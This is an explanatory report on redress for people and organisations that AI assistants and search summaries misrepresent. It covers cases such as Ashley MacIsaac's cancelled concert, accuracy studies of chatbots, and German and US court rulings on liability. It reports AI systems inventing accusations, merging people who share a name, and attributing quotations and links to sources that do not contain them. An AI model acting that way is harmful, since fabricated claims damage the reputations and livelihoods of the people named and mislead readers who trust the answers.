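# Redress for people and organisations misrepresented by AI systems

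## How AI systems come to misstate facts about people and organisations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions in fluent prose, and search engines now place AI-written summaries above their lists of links. Some of these answers contain false claims about real people, companies and publications. Redress is what the person or organisation can then obtain, such as a corrected answer, a published reply or money. Newspapers, press regulators and social media platforms have long had their own procedures for handling similar complaints. Procedures for AI answers are still forming. The first lawsuits date from 2023, and courts in the United States, Canada and Germany have since received such disputes.

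In one of the better documented cases, the Cape Breton fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play on 19 December 2025 at Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The council cancelled the concert after members of the community complained about a Google AI Overview, the summary that Google's software writes and shows above search results. By MacIsaac's account, the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, internet luring of a child and assault causing bodily harm, and said he was on the national sex offender registry. All of this was false. MacIsaac learned of the summary only when the First Nation confronted him with it. The convictions belonged to a man from Newfoundland who, MacIsaac told The Canadian Press, shared his surname (*AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, 2025).

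Other sources support the outline of MacIsaac's account. The First Nation apologised publicly, and Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, quotes its statement that the decision relied on "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". A Google spokesperson pointed out in December that the summary no longer linked him to the offences. It is less clear whether Google apologised. MacIsaac said in December that it had, but in his $1.5 million statement of claim, filed in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, he said that it had not. He dropped the case before any court had tested the claims. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that a notice of discontinuance ended it on 29 July 2026. The notice gives no reason and neither side answered questions, so it is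 not publicly known whether they settled.

### How an AI system composes an answer

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates what is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing. The program predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the program's billions of internal numbers so that later predictions are slightly closer. After training, what the model has learned from the text is stored in these numbers, with no separate record for each person.

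When a user asks who somebody is, the model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software picks one of the likelier fragments, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can produce different answers.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word, and no step in this process looks anything up. This matters little for a famous politician, because the training text repeats the main facts thousands of times and the likely continuation is usually true. A local musician or a mid-sized solar company may appear in only a handful of sentences, so the model can instead produce the kind of words that biographies and lawsuit summaries tend to contain, in the same assured tone as a correct answer. A statement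 produced this way, with no source behind it, is called a hallucination. Developers also train models to say when they lack information, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

An AI Overview is a search-based answer, which takes more stages to produce. The system turns the user's question into one or more search queries and fetches matching pages or passages. It adds these to the question in the text that the model has to continue. The model composes its answer fragment by fragment, as before, but the fetched passages make wording that reflects their content more likely. Finally, the system attaches links to some of the pages. Search makes answers more current and gives the user something to check, but the model still composes new sentences.

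Most AI search summaries seem to be accurate. Google told Android Authority that the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews provide accurate information and that they "reflect the information that exists on the web". Google has an obvious interest in saying so, but Clifton van der Linden, a McMaster University researcher who studies AI misinformation, also told Barrie 360 that many AI summaries are accurate. Lawsuits show that AI systems make false claims about people, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

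### Where the falsehood starts

A false claim in an answer can come from the model itself, from a web page the system fetched, or from the way the system combined several pages.

In the case of Mark Walters, an American radio host, the false claim originated with the model. In 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer included a claim that Walters was accused of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation. As the law firm Haynes Boone recounts, Walters was not a party to that lawsuit and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. No article or website had published the claim, so there was no source to correct. According to Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), a law firm's review of the early US suits, the false answers usually either have no traceable source or cite fabricated ones.

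An AI system can summarise a web page accurately and still spread a falsehood if the page is wrong. The best-known early failure of AI Overviews, the advice to put glue on pizza, came from a joke on Reddit. Pages about people can also be wrong, through carelessness or malice. The National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) mentions a Quebec businessman whom a web page falsely described as a convicted child molester. Google kept listing the page after he gave it proof that he had never been convicted of a sex crime, and Quebec's Court of Appeal awarded him $1.5 million. That case concerned an ordinary search link, but an AI answer based on the same page could easily have repeated the accusation, and the AI company could then have argued, with some justification, that its summary was faithful.

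Joining is the origin that best fits MacIsaac's case. The articles about the Newfoundland man's crimes and those about the fiddler may all have been correct, but they were treated as articles about one person. A human reader notices the differences in age, town and profession and hesitates, whereas a model has the same clues but can give more weight to a shared surname and region. Something similar happened to Jeffery Battle, a technologist who sued Microsoft in 2023 after its search engine Bing, using ChatGPT, merged him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist whose first name differs only in the order of two letters. Bing's answer included the other man's eighteen-year prison sentence.

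Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, and the links attached to an answer are an unreliable guide. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over AI Overviews about him. He alleges that one described him as "serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint adds that the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the sort. The television series "Black Bird" dramatises Keene's efforts to draw a confession from a prisoner serving life, so the software may plausibly have attributed that prisoner's sentence to Keene. That is a guess, and Keene has yet to prove his allegations. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, has sued Google over an answer stating that the state's attorney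 general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The company claims that customers left after seeing this. It could hardly have known, when it first read the answer, whether the model had invented the lawsuit or garbled a report about some other firm.

The source of an error determines who can correct it. If the error comes from a web page, the publisher can fix the page, and later search-based answers may improve. If the model made up the claim or the system mixed up two people, writing to publishers achieves nothing, and only the AI company can change the output.

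### What makes this unlike a newspaper error

A newspaper that names the wrong man as a criminal prints the same text for every reader of that edition, and he can buy a copy. An AI answer has no fixed text. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled* explains that AI Overviews are generated afresh for each search, and that a subject cannot foresee how people might phrase a question about him. Google itself describes the feature as "dynamic and frequently changing". Keene's complaint dates one wording to late May 2025 and a further claim, about the murders of three women, to a later date. It attributes another wording, in which his name "refers to a criminal", to a search about his net worth. He alleges that in June 2026 another version placed his supposed life sentence in Butner, North Carolina. A complaint about any one of these statements would not address the others.

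Two people may therefore ask about the same man on the same day and come away with different impressions, and he will probably see neither answer. MacIsaac learned of the summary because an organiser showed it to him. He has since wondered whether other people read similar answers and decided against booking him or, worse, came to see him as a threat. He has no way to find out, whereas he could have asked a newspaper for its circulation figures.

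A false claim can also reach very few readers, which can limit the harm. Riehl was the only person who received ChatGPT's claim about Walters. He doubted it from the start and established within 90 minutes that it was false. The people in Sipekne'katik who read about MacIsaac believed what they saw, and a council acted on it. The harm therefore depends a great deal on who asks and what they do next. Many AI Overviews carry a small warning that AI responses may include mistakes, and all of them include links, but readers seldom follow these. 404 Media's *Google's AI Is Destroying Search, the Internet, and Your Brain* reports that the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults and found that only about 1% of Google searches led to a click on a link inside the AI summary.

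When a newspaper makes an error, somebody can ask the reporter, who has notes, and the editor who approved the copy what they relied on. Nobody at Google chose the sentence about MacIsaac or read it before the public did. An AI company may be able to reconstruct which pages its system fetched for a search-based answer, but for an answer from the model's memory there is generally no record comparable to a reporter's notes. This makes it much harder to explain why the system wrote something than it is for a newspaper.

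### The parties, and what a remedy can do

Most of these disputes involve four parties. The affected party is the person or organisation the false claim is about. It may well be a business, such as Wolf River Electric, or a publisher. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports on a Munich court's 2026 ruling about AI summaries that had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The user is the person who asked the question and read the answer, and is usually the only one who could have saved a copy. The AI company runs the system and can change its answers. The source website published the pages that a search-based answer draws on, and may have done nothing wrong. If Keene is right, Google's answer misrepresented Wikipedia too, by crediting it with a statement it had not made.

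Harm can also extend beyond these four. In MacIsaac's case, the users were community members, and the council decided to cancel.

The affected party may want several different things, and getting one does not bring the others. The most obvious is a correction, which replaces the false statement with a true one or tells readers that it was false. An AI answer has no single text to amend, so correcting it means changing the system's future answers, which engineers can attempt in several ways. The National Post found that by May 2026, searches for MacIsaac's name brought up summaries that mentioned the earlier errors, and a search for the Newfoundland man's offences produced a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. Google may have arranged this, or its software may have picked up the press coverage. Either way, the correction is awkward because people who had never heard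 the accusation now see it alongside the denial.

A cruder remedy is a block, where the AI company stops the system from producing a particular statement or from answering on a subject at all. After The Guardian reported on faulty health answers, Google switched off AI Overviews for searches about liver tests, according to eMarketer's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*. Such a block works quickly, but it removes accurate answers along with wrong ones. That may be no loss to a private individual, but it might matter to a musician who wants audiences to find him.

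Some affected parties would rather give their own account, and a reply lets them do so where the disputed statement appeared. MacIsaac gave his account to newspapers, which is an option for a well-known performer with a striking story. He has said that the larger worry is what happens to a "Joe Smith" without his public profile.

None of this reaches the people who have already read the false answer. Telling them it was false is a separate task, and for MacIsaac it was arguably the urgent one, because he was afraid to go on stage a few days after learning of the summary. The First Nation did part of this when its public apology told the community that this was a case of mistaken identity. According to MacIsaac's claim, as reported by CKOM, Google did not contact even him, although it is the party most likely to have a record of which searches produced the false summary.

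The last function is financial compensation for lost work, damaged reputation or distress. MacIsaac's claim ended without a ruling on compensation. In the United States, plaintiffs in the first suits had little success in court, although in 2026 judges allowed two against Google to go forward, Keene's in part and one by the activist Robby Starbuck (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Payment does not by itself change the system's future answers.

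Older institutions perform some of these functions for other kinds of statement. A press regulator rules on complaints against newspapers under a written code. A newspaper's corrections column acknowledges the paper's errors and gives the correct facts. A platform appeal board reviews a social media company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. A libel court decides whether a defendant is liable for a false statement that damaged someone's reputation, and can award money. All four usually start from an article or post that the complainant can show them, whereas MacIsaac had to get the statement about him from a concert organiser.

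## What counts as misrepresentation

A workable definition of misrepresentation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable party that reaches someone else. Ashley MacIsaac's case clearly meets this definition because the summary attributed another man's convictions to him by name, and members of the community read it.

Damage is deliberately left out of the definition. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an example in which three popular language models answered a question about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. A wrong title does a researcher very little damage, but it is false and it is about him, so he has a fair claim to a correction, though the damage matters if he asks for money.

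### Hard cases

Suppose two dentists in one city are called Anna Weber, and one of them lost her licence for fraud. If an AI system states that a dentist named Anna Weber lost her licence, the statement is true but may still drive patients away from the other. Which woman it is about depends on the question and the rest of the answer. If the answer gives the honest dentist's address next to the fraud, it is false about her. If nothing in the answer distinguishes the two women, it is more ambiguous than false. The honest Weber can then reasonably ask the AI company to add an identifying detail, such as a clinic or an age, but not to remove a true fact about someone else.

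An AI answer can also misrepresent someone by being out of date. A statement that a company is under investigation may have been true in 2020 but is false if the investigators have since closed the file. Journalists who tested four assistants for the BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that outdated information was one of the most common errors. Gemini named Paul Van Tigchelt as Belgium's justice minister after he had left the post. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Readers can adjust for the date on an old newspaper article, but an AI answer is written in the present tense on the day of the question, so the fair test is whether it is true on that day.

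An answer can also misrepresent someone when each statement in it is true. Copilot, for example, wrongly implied a causal link between two real events: Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump and the argument over whether he had made a Nazi salute. Answers should be judged by what an ordinary reader would take from the whole.

Judging an AI answer as a whole can also help the company that produced it. In 2025, a group of plastic surgeons asked the Regional Court in Frankfurt for an urgent order against Google over an AI Overview on penis enlargement. According to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*, the overview contained the claim that the part of the organ hidden inside the body "is severed and moved to the outside". Surgeons actually cut only the ligaments that hold it in place, and the applicants argued that the sentence would frighten patients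 away. The court rejected the application on 10 September, finding the text "ultimately not false". Bullet points just below the sentence described the loosening of the ligaments correctly, and the judges thought that a reader of the full overview would understand the operation.

heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the outcome slightly differently. In its account the sentence was false, but in context it was not serious enough to be an "unreasonable" impediment to the surgeons' business, which is what German competition law requires. On PPC Land's account there was no misrepresentation at all, and on heise's there was a minor one that did not justify an injunction. Both agree that the judges considered it possible for a false AI Overview to break competition law. The court also held that health information has to meet particularly strict standards of accuracy, and it doubted Google's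 argument that the company had no influence over what its software wrote. So the surgeons lost on one sentence, and the next applicant with a plainly false summary has something to build on.

Judging a summary by its whole text only works if readers see all of it. An AI Overview often shows just its opening until the user presses a button to expand it, so a true bullet point further down does little for someone who never expands it. Munich judges had skimming readers in mind when they ruled against Google in 2026. A better test is therefore to judge the text that a user sees without further clicks. The surgeons would also have failed the definition for the simpler reason that the summary named none of them. They could go to court because competition law protects businesses from obstruction by a dominant company, whether or not anyone has named them.

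Opinions fall outside the definition, but answers that give opinions often include factual claims, such as who holds them. The BBC/EBU testers asked "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and no document can prove the answer true or false. But Perplexity's reply to the German broadcaster ARD said that ARD's news programme Tagesschau had described Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", and the Tagesschau page it cited contained no such description. Tagesschau could therefore complain of a misrepresentation, although Orbán could not.

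A user may also ask for fiction. If someone requests a comic scene in which a named mayor takes a bribe, the user knows the scene is made up, and the answer conveys no fact about the mayor. If the user then posts the scene as a genuine transcript, the mayor's complaint is against the user. The exception for fiction should cover only what the user asked the system to invent. Someone who tells an assistant to talk like a Victorian historian and then asks about the mayor's career still expects accurate facts about that career.

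Leading questions are harder, because the user supplies the accusation and may sincerely want to know whether it is true. PPC Land reports that in the Munich case, the search that produced the false claims combined a publisher's name with the German word for a fraud scheme. Even if few people would type this, as an AI company might argue, those who do are often customers deciding whether to pay, and a false answer probably harms them and the firm more than it would anywhere else.

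Assistants' resistance to questions with false premises varies between tests. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots in February 2026 with questions based on same-day BBC reports. Models that answered 88–96% of well-formed questions correctly fell to between 19% and 70% when the question contained a subtle false premise. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, got better results in August with 30 questions built on foreign propaganda. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes one question, which was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists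 had probably already rebutted much of this propaganda, which would have given the chatbots something to find, whereas a new rumour about a plumber will have no published rebuttal.

The definition's last element excludes an answer that only the affected party has seen. If a man asks an assistant about himself and reads that he has been to prison, that answer has not yet damaged his reputation. Enforcing this element strictly would be unfair, because he cannot see the answers that others receive. If an ordinary question about him produces the claim on several attempts, it is reasonable to assume that other people have read it or soon will. In Mark Walters's case, a single journalist read the claim and did not believe it. That is enough for misrepresentation, though the journalist's disbelief matters a great deal when assessing harm.

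### Five kinds of error

The appropriate remedy depends on how the error arose.

| Kind of error | Example | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | ChatGPT's claim that Walters stood accused of embezzlement | The AI company corrects or blocks the claim, since there is no source to fix |
| Mixing up names | MacIsaac and the man from Newfoundland | The AI company makes its system keep the two people apart and leaves the true facts about each in place |
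| Misreading a real source | ChatGPT's account of Merseyside Police, below | The AI company corrects the answer against the cited page |
| Repeating a false source | A faithful summary of a web page that wrongly calls a businessman a convict | The publisher corrects the page, and the AI company stops using it in the meantime |
| False attribution | Perplexity's quotations from Birmingham City Council, below | The AI company removes the attribution, even if the claim itself is true |

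The Merseyside example concerns Peter Sullivan, whose murder conviction judges quashed after he had spent more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT answered that the police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited made clear that the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. This error in timing makes the force look as if it had waited for the court. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". Errors of this kind are relatively easy to settle, because both sides can check the cited article.

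A false attribution often misrepresents both the person or organisation quoted and the publisher cited. When a BBC tester asked about a strike by refuse workers, Perplexity attributed a statement to a Birmingham City Council spokesperson and linked to a BBC article. The article did not contain the statement, and the testers could not find it anywhere else. The answer therefore misrepresented the council, which had apparently never made the statement, and the BBC, which had never reported it. Correcting only the facts about the strike would not have helped either of them. Several assistants also produced links to articles that did not exist, some of them on broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that such links would make readers suspect it of quietly deleting stories. Publishers have reason to care about this, since 42% of British adults in a BBC survey said they would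 trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

The links attached to an answer don't reliably show where an error started, so a complaints process should not require people to name the kind of error before anyone looks at their complaint.

### How often it happens

The BBC/EBU study is the best evidence on organisations, or at least on news organisations. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, including members of the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), each put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use that broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any opinions the assistant had added. Extra questions from some broadcasters brought the total to just over 3,000 answers. According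 to DW (2025), the journalists did not know which assistant had written which answer.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation's accuracy. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30–37% for the other three assistants, almost entirely because of its sourcing. Rates of inaccuracy were similar across all four, at 18–22%.

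The 45% includes answers that may not misrepresent anyone, since having no links counts as a serious sourcing problem. A closer measure of misrepresentation is how often an assistant credited a named outlet with a claim that the links did not support. The journalists found this in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The study acknowledges that Gemini's figure may be inflated, because the instruction to use a particular broadcaster's material could have prompted it to mention that broadcaster. The raters also worked for organisations that compete with these products for readers, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Some quotations were invented regardless of who rated them, but a neutral panel might have been more lenient on matters of degree.

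Answers seem to be improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, though the samples were small (362 and 237 answers). The EBU does not appear to have published a repeat in 2026, and in July it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The assistants it tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT running GPT-4o, are now well out of date. In the February 2026 test, the best chatbots got over 90% of multiple-choice questions about that day's news right, but their accuracy fell 11–13% when they had to answer in their own words.

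Oumi, a company that builds AI models, studied Google's summaries more recently at the request of the New York Times. Its software searched Google for questions from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions, and saved the AI Overviews that appeared. One AI model judged whether each summary answered the question correctly, another judged whether the cited passages supported each claim, and people checked a small sample. In early 2026, about 91% of the summaries had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their links. About a third of all claims lacked support. Accuracy had risen since late 2025, while support had fallen. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* puts the share of correct answers not fully supported by their links at 37% in late 2025 and 56% in early 2026.

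Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. Oumi's reply to the first objection is reasonable, because each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own cleaned-up version differ by no more than about three percentage points. The second objection is stronger because SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard. The 9% error rate therefore shouldn't be applied to all Google searches, although the New York Times did something close to this when it estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Unsupported claims are also not necessarily false, but a reader who follows the links may be unable to tell whether they are true.

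None of these studies measured how often AI systems misrepresent individuals. Their questions were about news events and checkable trivia, and an error about a death toll or a tariff doesn't misrepresent anyone. There is some evidence that models make more errors per question about obscure people. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found models invent more about subjects that are rarer in their training data. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, and one OpenAI model's error rate fell from 11% to 5% when at least one of the pair was extremely famous. However, few people ask about an obscure person. Researchers could measure the rate of misrepresentation by asking assistants about a few thousand ordinary people whose records are known and who have agreed to take part. Google has better data than any outsider,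 but according to heise it does not publish its error rates.

### How wide the definition should be

Many people who object to an AI answer will not dispute its facts. In its *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026), LG Berlin II rejected a perfume company's request, under trademark and competition law, for an order against AI-generated content about imitations of its scents. A maker of expensive perfume has an obvious reason to dislike such content, but shoppers might want it.

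If misrepresentation included tone, emphasis or unfavourable truth, the complaints process would mostly serve organisations managing their reputations. A company that has paid three pollution fines, for example, has a strong incentive to complain that answers "dwell on" them, and the staff to do it every week. A reviewer can check a false claim against a court record, but no record shows how much of an answer should be about the fines. The AI company would have to either argue about proportion or drop the fines from its answers, and dropping them would be easier. Users would then lose true information without knowing it.

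There is still a serious case for a wider definition. An AI answer is short and often the only thing its reader sees, so the reader's impression depends heavily on which facts it includes. Suppose an answer about a restaurant owner spends three of its four sentences on a hygiene penalty from 2009. Every sentence may be true, but most readers would still get the wrong idea of how she runs her kitchen today. Journalists who rated AI answers for the BBC and EBU marked them down for missing context and for opinions the assistant had added. An owner without a public profile has little chance of getting her side into the sources that the next answer will use.

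The whole-answer test covers the worst of these cases without widening the definition. If an answer mentions a man's arrest for fraud but not his acquittal, ordinary readers will wrongly assume that the accusation still stands, and he should be able to have the acquittal added. The restaurant owner should likewise be able to have the date of the penalty added if the answer omits it. If the date is there and she only thinks that three sentences are too many, she may well be right, but that is a criticism of the product, and she should not be able to compel a change.

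## Whose statement an AI answer is

A person who can show that an AI answer misrepresents her still has to find someone with a duty to put it right. The law is usually stricter about a company's own words than about words it passes on. A newspaper is responsible for its articles, whereas a search engine that lists a libellous page generally has no duty to act until someone complains, and in the United States often not even then. Her chance of redress therefore depends largely on whether the answer counts as the company's own statement, a display of what other people have written, or a text with no speaker.

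### The argument for each view

The argument that an AI answer is the company's own statement starts from the premise that whoever composes a sentence and shows it to the public is making a statement. The company's system composes the sentence, often in words that appear on no other page. The company also built the system, decides what it can draw on and offers the result as an answer to the user's question. The first premise is the most open to attack, because no employee wrote the sentence or knew about it. But a bank that sends a customer a letter wrongly demanding money can't disown the letter on the grounds that a program filled in the name.

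Others see the answer as a display of other people's words. Search engines have always shown fragments of web pages, and few readers think Google vouches for them. On this view, an AI summary does the same at greater length, with links to its sources. This describes a faithful summary well, because any false accusation in it comes from the page. The argument fails when no page contains the accusation, as with ChatGPT's claim about Mark Walters, because the system is then not displaying anyone else's words.

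The remaining view is that an AI answer is nobody's statement, because a statement needs someone who means it. A language model calculates likely words, and nobody at the company chose them. This may be right about language, but it is a poor guide to responsibility. The company offers its answers as information, and users read them that way. People also often have to deal with harm they caused unintentionally. Lack of intent may be a good reason not to make a company pay damages, but it is a weak reason to leave a falsehood uncorrected.

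### Two earlier German rulings

German courts have gone furthest with this question. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop interfering with another person's rights without finding them at fault. Most of these cases depend on the distinction between direct and indirect interferers, which Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer only contributes to it, as a search engine does by listing someone else's page. An indirect interferer becomes liable once someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

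In February 2024 the Regional Court in Kiel applied the stricter category to an online directory that compiled company information automatically from official registers. The software had matched a notice to the wrong company, so the directory showed a solvent business as about to be struck off for lack of assets. The operator pointed out that no human had been involved, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to publish its directory with this software. The mistake closely resembles the one that led to Ashley MacIsaac losing his concert, although the program did not compose prose as a chatbot does.

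In September 2025, the Regional Court in Hamburg issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI over a false statement by its chatbot, Grok. Grok had posted on the social network X that the German campaigning organisation Campact received taxpayers' money. The case was easier than one about a search summary, because Grok posts under its own name and the post had no list of other people's pages beneath it.

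### The Munich judgment

The fullest reasoning so far is in LG München I (2026), a judgment of Munich Regional Court I dated 28 May 2026 (case 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which sells its titles through an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines. When users typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* (fraud scheme).

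The AI Overview of 20 January 2026 opened with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. According to the summary, customers ended up in paid subscriptions without knowing it, received further demands after paying, could not open digital content they had bought and could not reach anyone by phone. The firm supposedly kept changing its name to cover its tracks. The summary advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to find a specialist lawyer. A version from six days later added that people had received bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many of them could not remember.

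Google's software had mixed the publishers up with other firms. The first source it linked, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the German publishers' and booksellers' association supplied a sworn statement that no connection existed. Google offered nothing specific against it.

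The court held that the summary was Google's own content and that Google was therefore a direct interferer. This was partly because the summary answered the question with a "Yes", sorted the material under headings that none of the sources used, and gave advice. The judges put more weight on the fact that it made claims found on none of the linked pages. They also attributed the output to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence how it worked.

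Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court: one from 2013 about autocomplete and one from 2018 about search results. Both limited the operator's duty to cases where someone had pointed out a violation. The 2018 decision rested partly on the idea that the internet would be unusable without search engines, and partly on the fact that a search engine cannot investigate strangers' pages. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to the AI summary. They considered it a convenience, since people can find their way around with ordinary links. Google can also compare the summary with the pages behind it without contacting their writers.

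The point about checking is the more persuasive of the two. Many hobby forums are also dispensable, yet the law protects them from automatic liability for what their members post. But comparing the AI answer with its sources would have exposed the error here, because the leading source was about another company.

Google also argued that its links showed readers where the information came from, and that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that under press law, a newspaper is liable for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression, because many people read only the front page. The judges found that the AI Overview also made a complete claim by itself, with no hint that its content might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. A prominent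 warning would weaken part of this reasoning, but not the court's main point that a speaker is liable for a falsehood even if readers could have disproved it. American courts have given warnings more weight.

The host exemption did not help Google either. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects a company that stores information for its users, such as a forum or a video site, from liability for illegal content as long as it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it does. The court decided that Google was doing more than hosting, because the text was its own. It also noted that courts can still order even a genuine host to stop an infringement. The exemption would therefore matter most in a claim for damages, which the publishers had not made.

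The court's last argument was that the publishers had no claim against the law firm, which had written nothing about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers would have no remedy for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. A similar problem arose in Australia. UTS (2026), from the University of Technology Sydney, describes how Google's AI summaries named an illustrator as the alleged killer in a historical child murder. The illustrator's only connection with the case was a drawing for The Sydney Morning Herald, which had printed the usual credit. The newspaper had done nothing wrong, and only Google could correct the claim, which it quickly did.

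This argument shows that the AI company must answer for such claims, but not that it must do so before anyone has complained. The judges said that a duty to check might arise only after notice, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained and a similar summary had still appeared. The ruling is therefore narrower than the headlines about Google's "own words" suggest, although the judges did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations.

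There is also some tension in how the judges handled free speech. They classed the line about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but found it unlawful because it rested on the false connection with other firms. They gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. They therefore treated the statement as Google's own when assigning responsibility, but only partly as Google's own when deciding how much protection to give it. That is defensible for a false accusation, but a court could use the same reasoning against an unwelcome AI answer with a sound factual basis.

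### What the court ordered

The court prohibited Google from repeating the false claims, and the order is not limited to Germany. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or up to six months' detention for members of its management. The texts had stopped appearing by the time of the judgment, but the court still issued the order because Google had not made a binding promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them, and its software might produce them again. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

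The court refused two of the publishers' requests. The first concerned the claim that they worked with a debt-collection firm. Google had to prove that the seriously damaging claims were true, and customer complaints on review sites were not enough. Working with a debt collector is not shameful in the same way, so the publishers had to prove that this claim was false, and they had not done so. The second request was for a ban on stating that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. The judges found no such statement in either summary. This is puzzling, because the first summary, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning of a "known scheme" that works this way. Perhaps the judges thought the warning described the scheme and not the publishers, but few customers would have made that distinction.

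The order is preliminary. Google announced on 12 June 2026 that it would appeal, and no higher court appears to have ruled yet. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* entry on the case lists the injunction as in force.

### The opposite answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II took almost the opposite view of the same feature in the perfume company's trademark case. Users had asked for "scent twins", cheaper imitations of well-known perfumes, and the summaries listed suppliers. The court held that Google did not steer the content of the summaries or make them look like its own advertising, and that it only provided the technical means for showing other people's content.

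The two courts flatly disagree about Google's control over AI answers, and each is partly right. Google does not choose which perfume an answer mentions, but it does decide whether the feature exists, which pages it can use and how carefully the system compares a summary with its sources. A remedy requires this second kind of control.

The rulings can largely be reconciled. The question in trademark law is whether a company used a brand in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than whether it made a statement. The facts also differed. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the cases, the perfume summaries largely kept to what the search results contained and linked each statement to one of them, while the Munich summaries did not. If other courts follow this line, a company will be directly liable for what its system adds to its sources, while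 its liability for faithful summaries will be closer to a search engine's.

Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability, and also cites the plastic surgeons' case in Frankfurt and a ruling from Hamm. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. That appeal may lead to the first ruling on the issue from the highest civil court, though under a different statute. Vetrugno's list leaves out Berlin, so "convergence" is probably too strong for now.

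### Section 230 in the United States

American law starts from a much broader protection. Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled against a man defamed by anonymous posts on AOL, and judges have since generally held that a website keeps this protection after someone complains, so a company can leave up a post it knows is false without being liable for it.

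The protection covers only information that somebody else provided. The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Most legal scholars who have written on the question, including Eugene Volokh, doubt that generated text qualifies, because the AI company's own system creates the sentence. Nobody else provided the claim that Walters was accused of embezzlement, for example. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said they do not think it covers generative AI. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the statute does not protect poetry written by a program.

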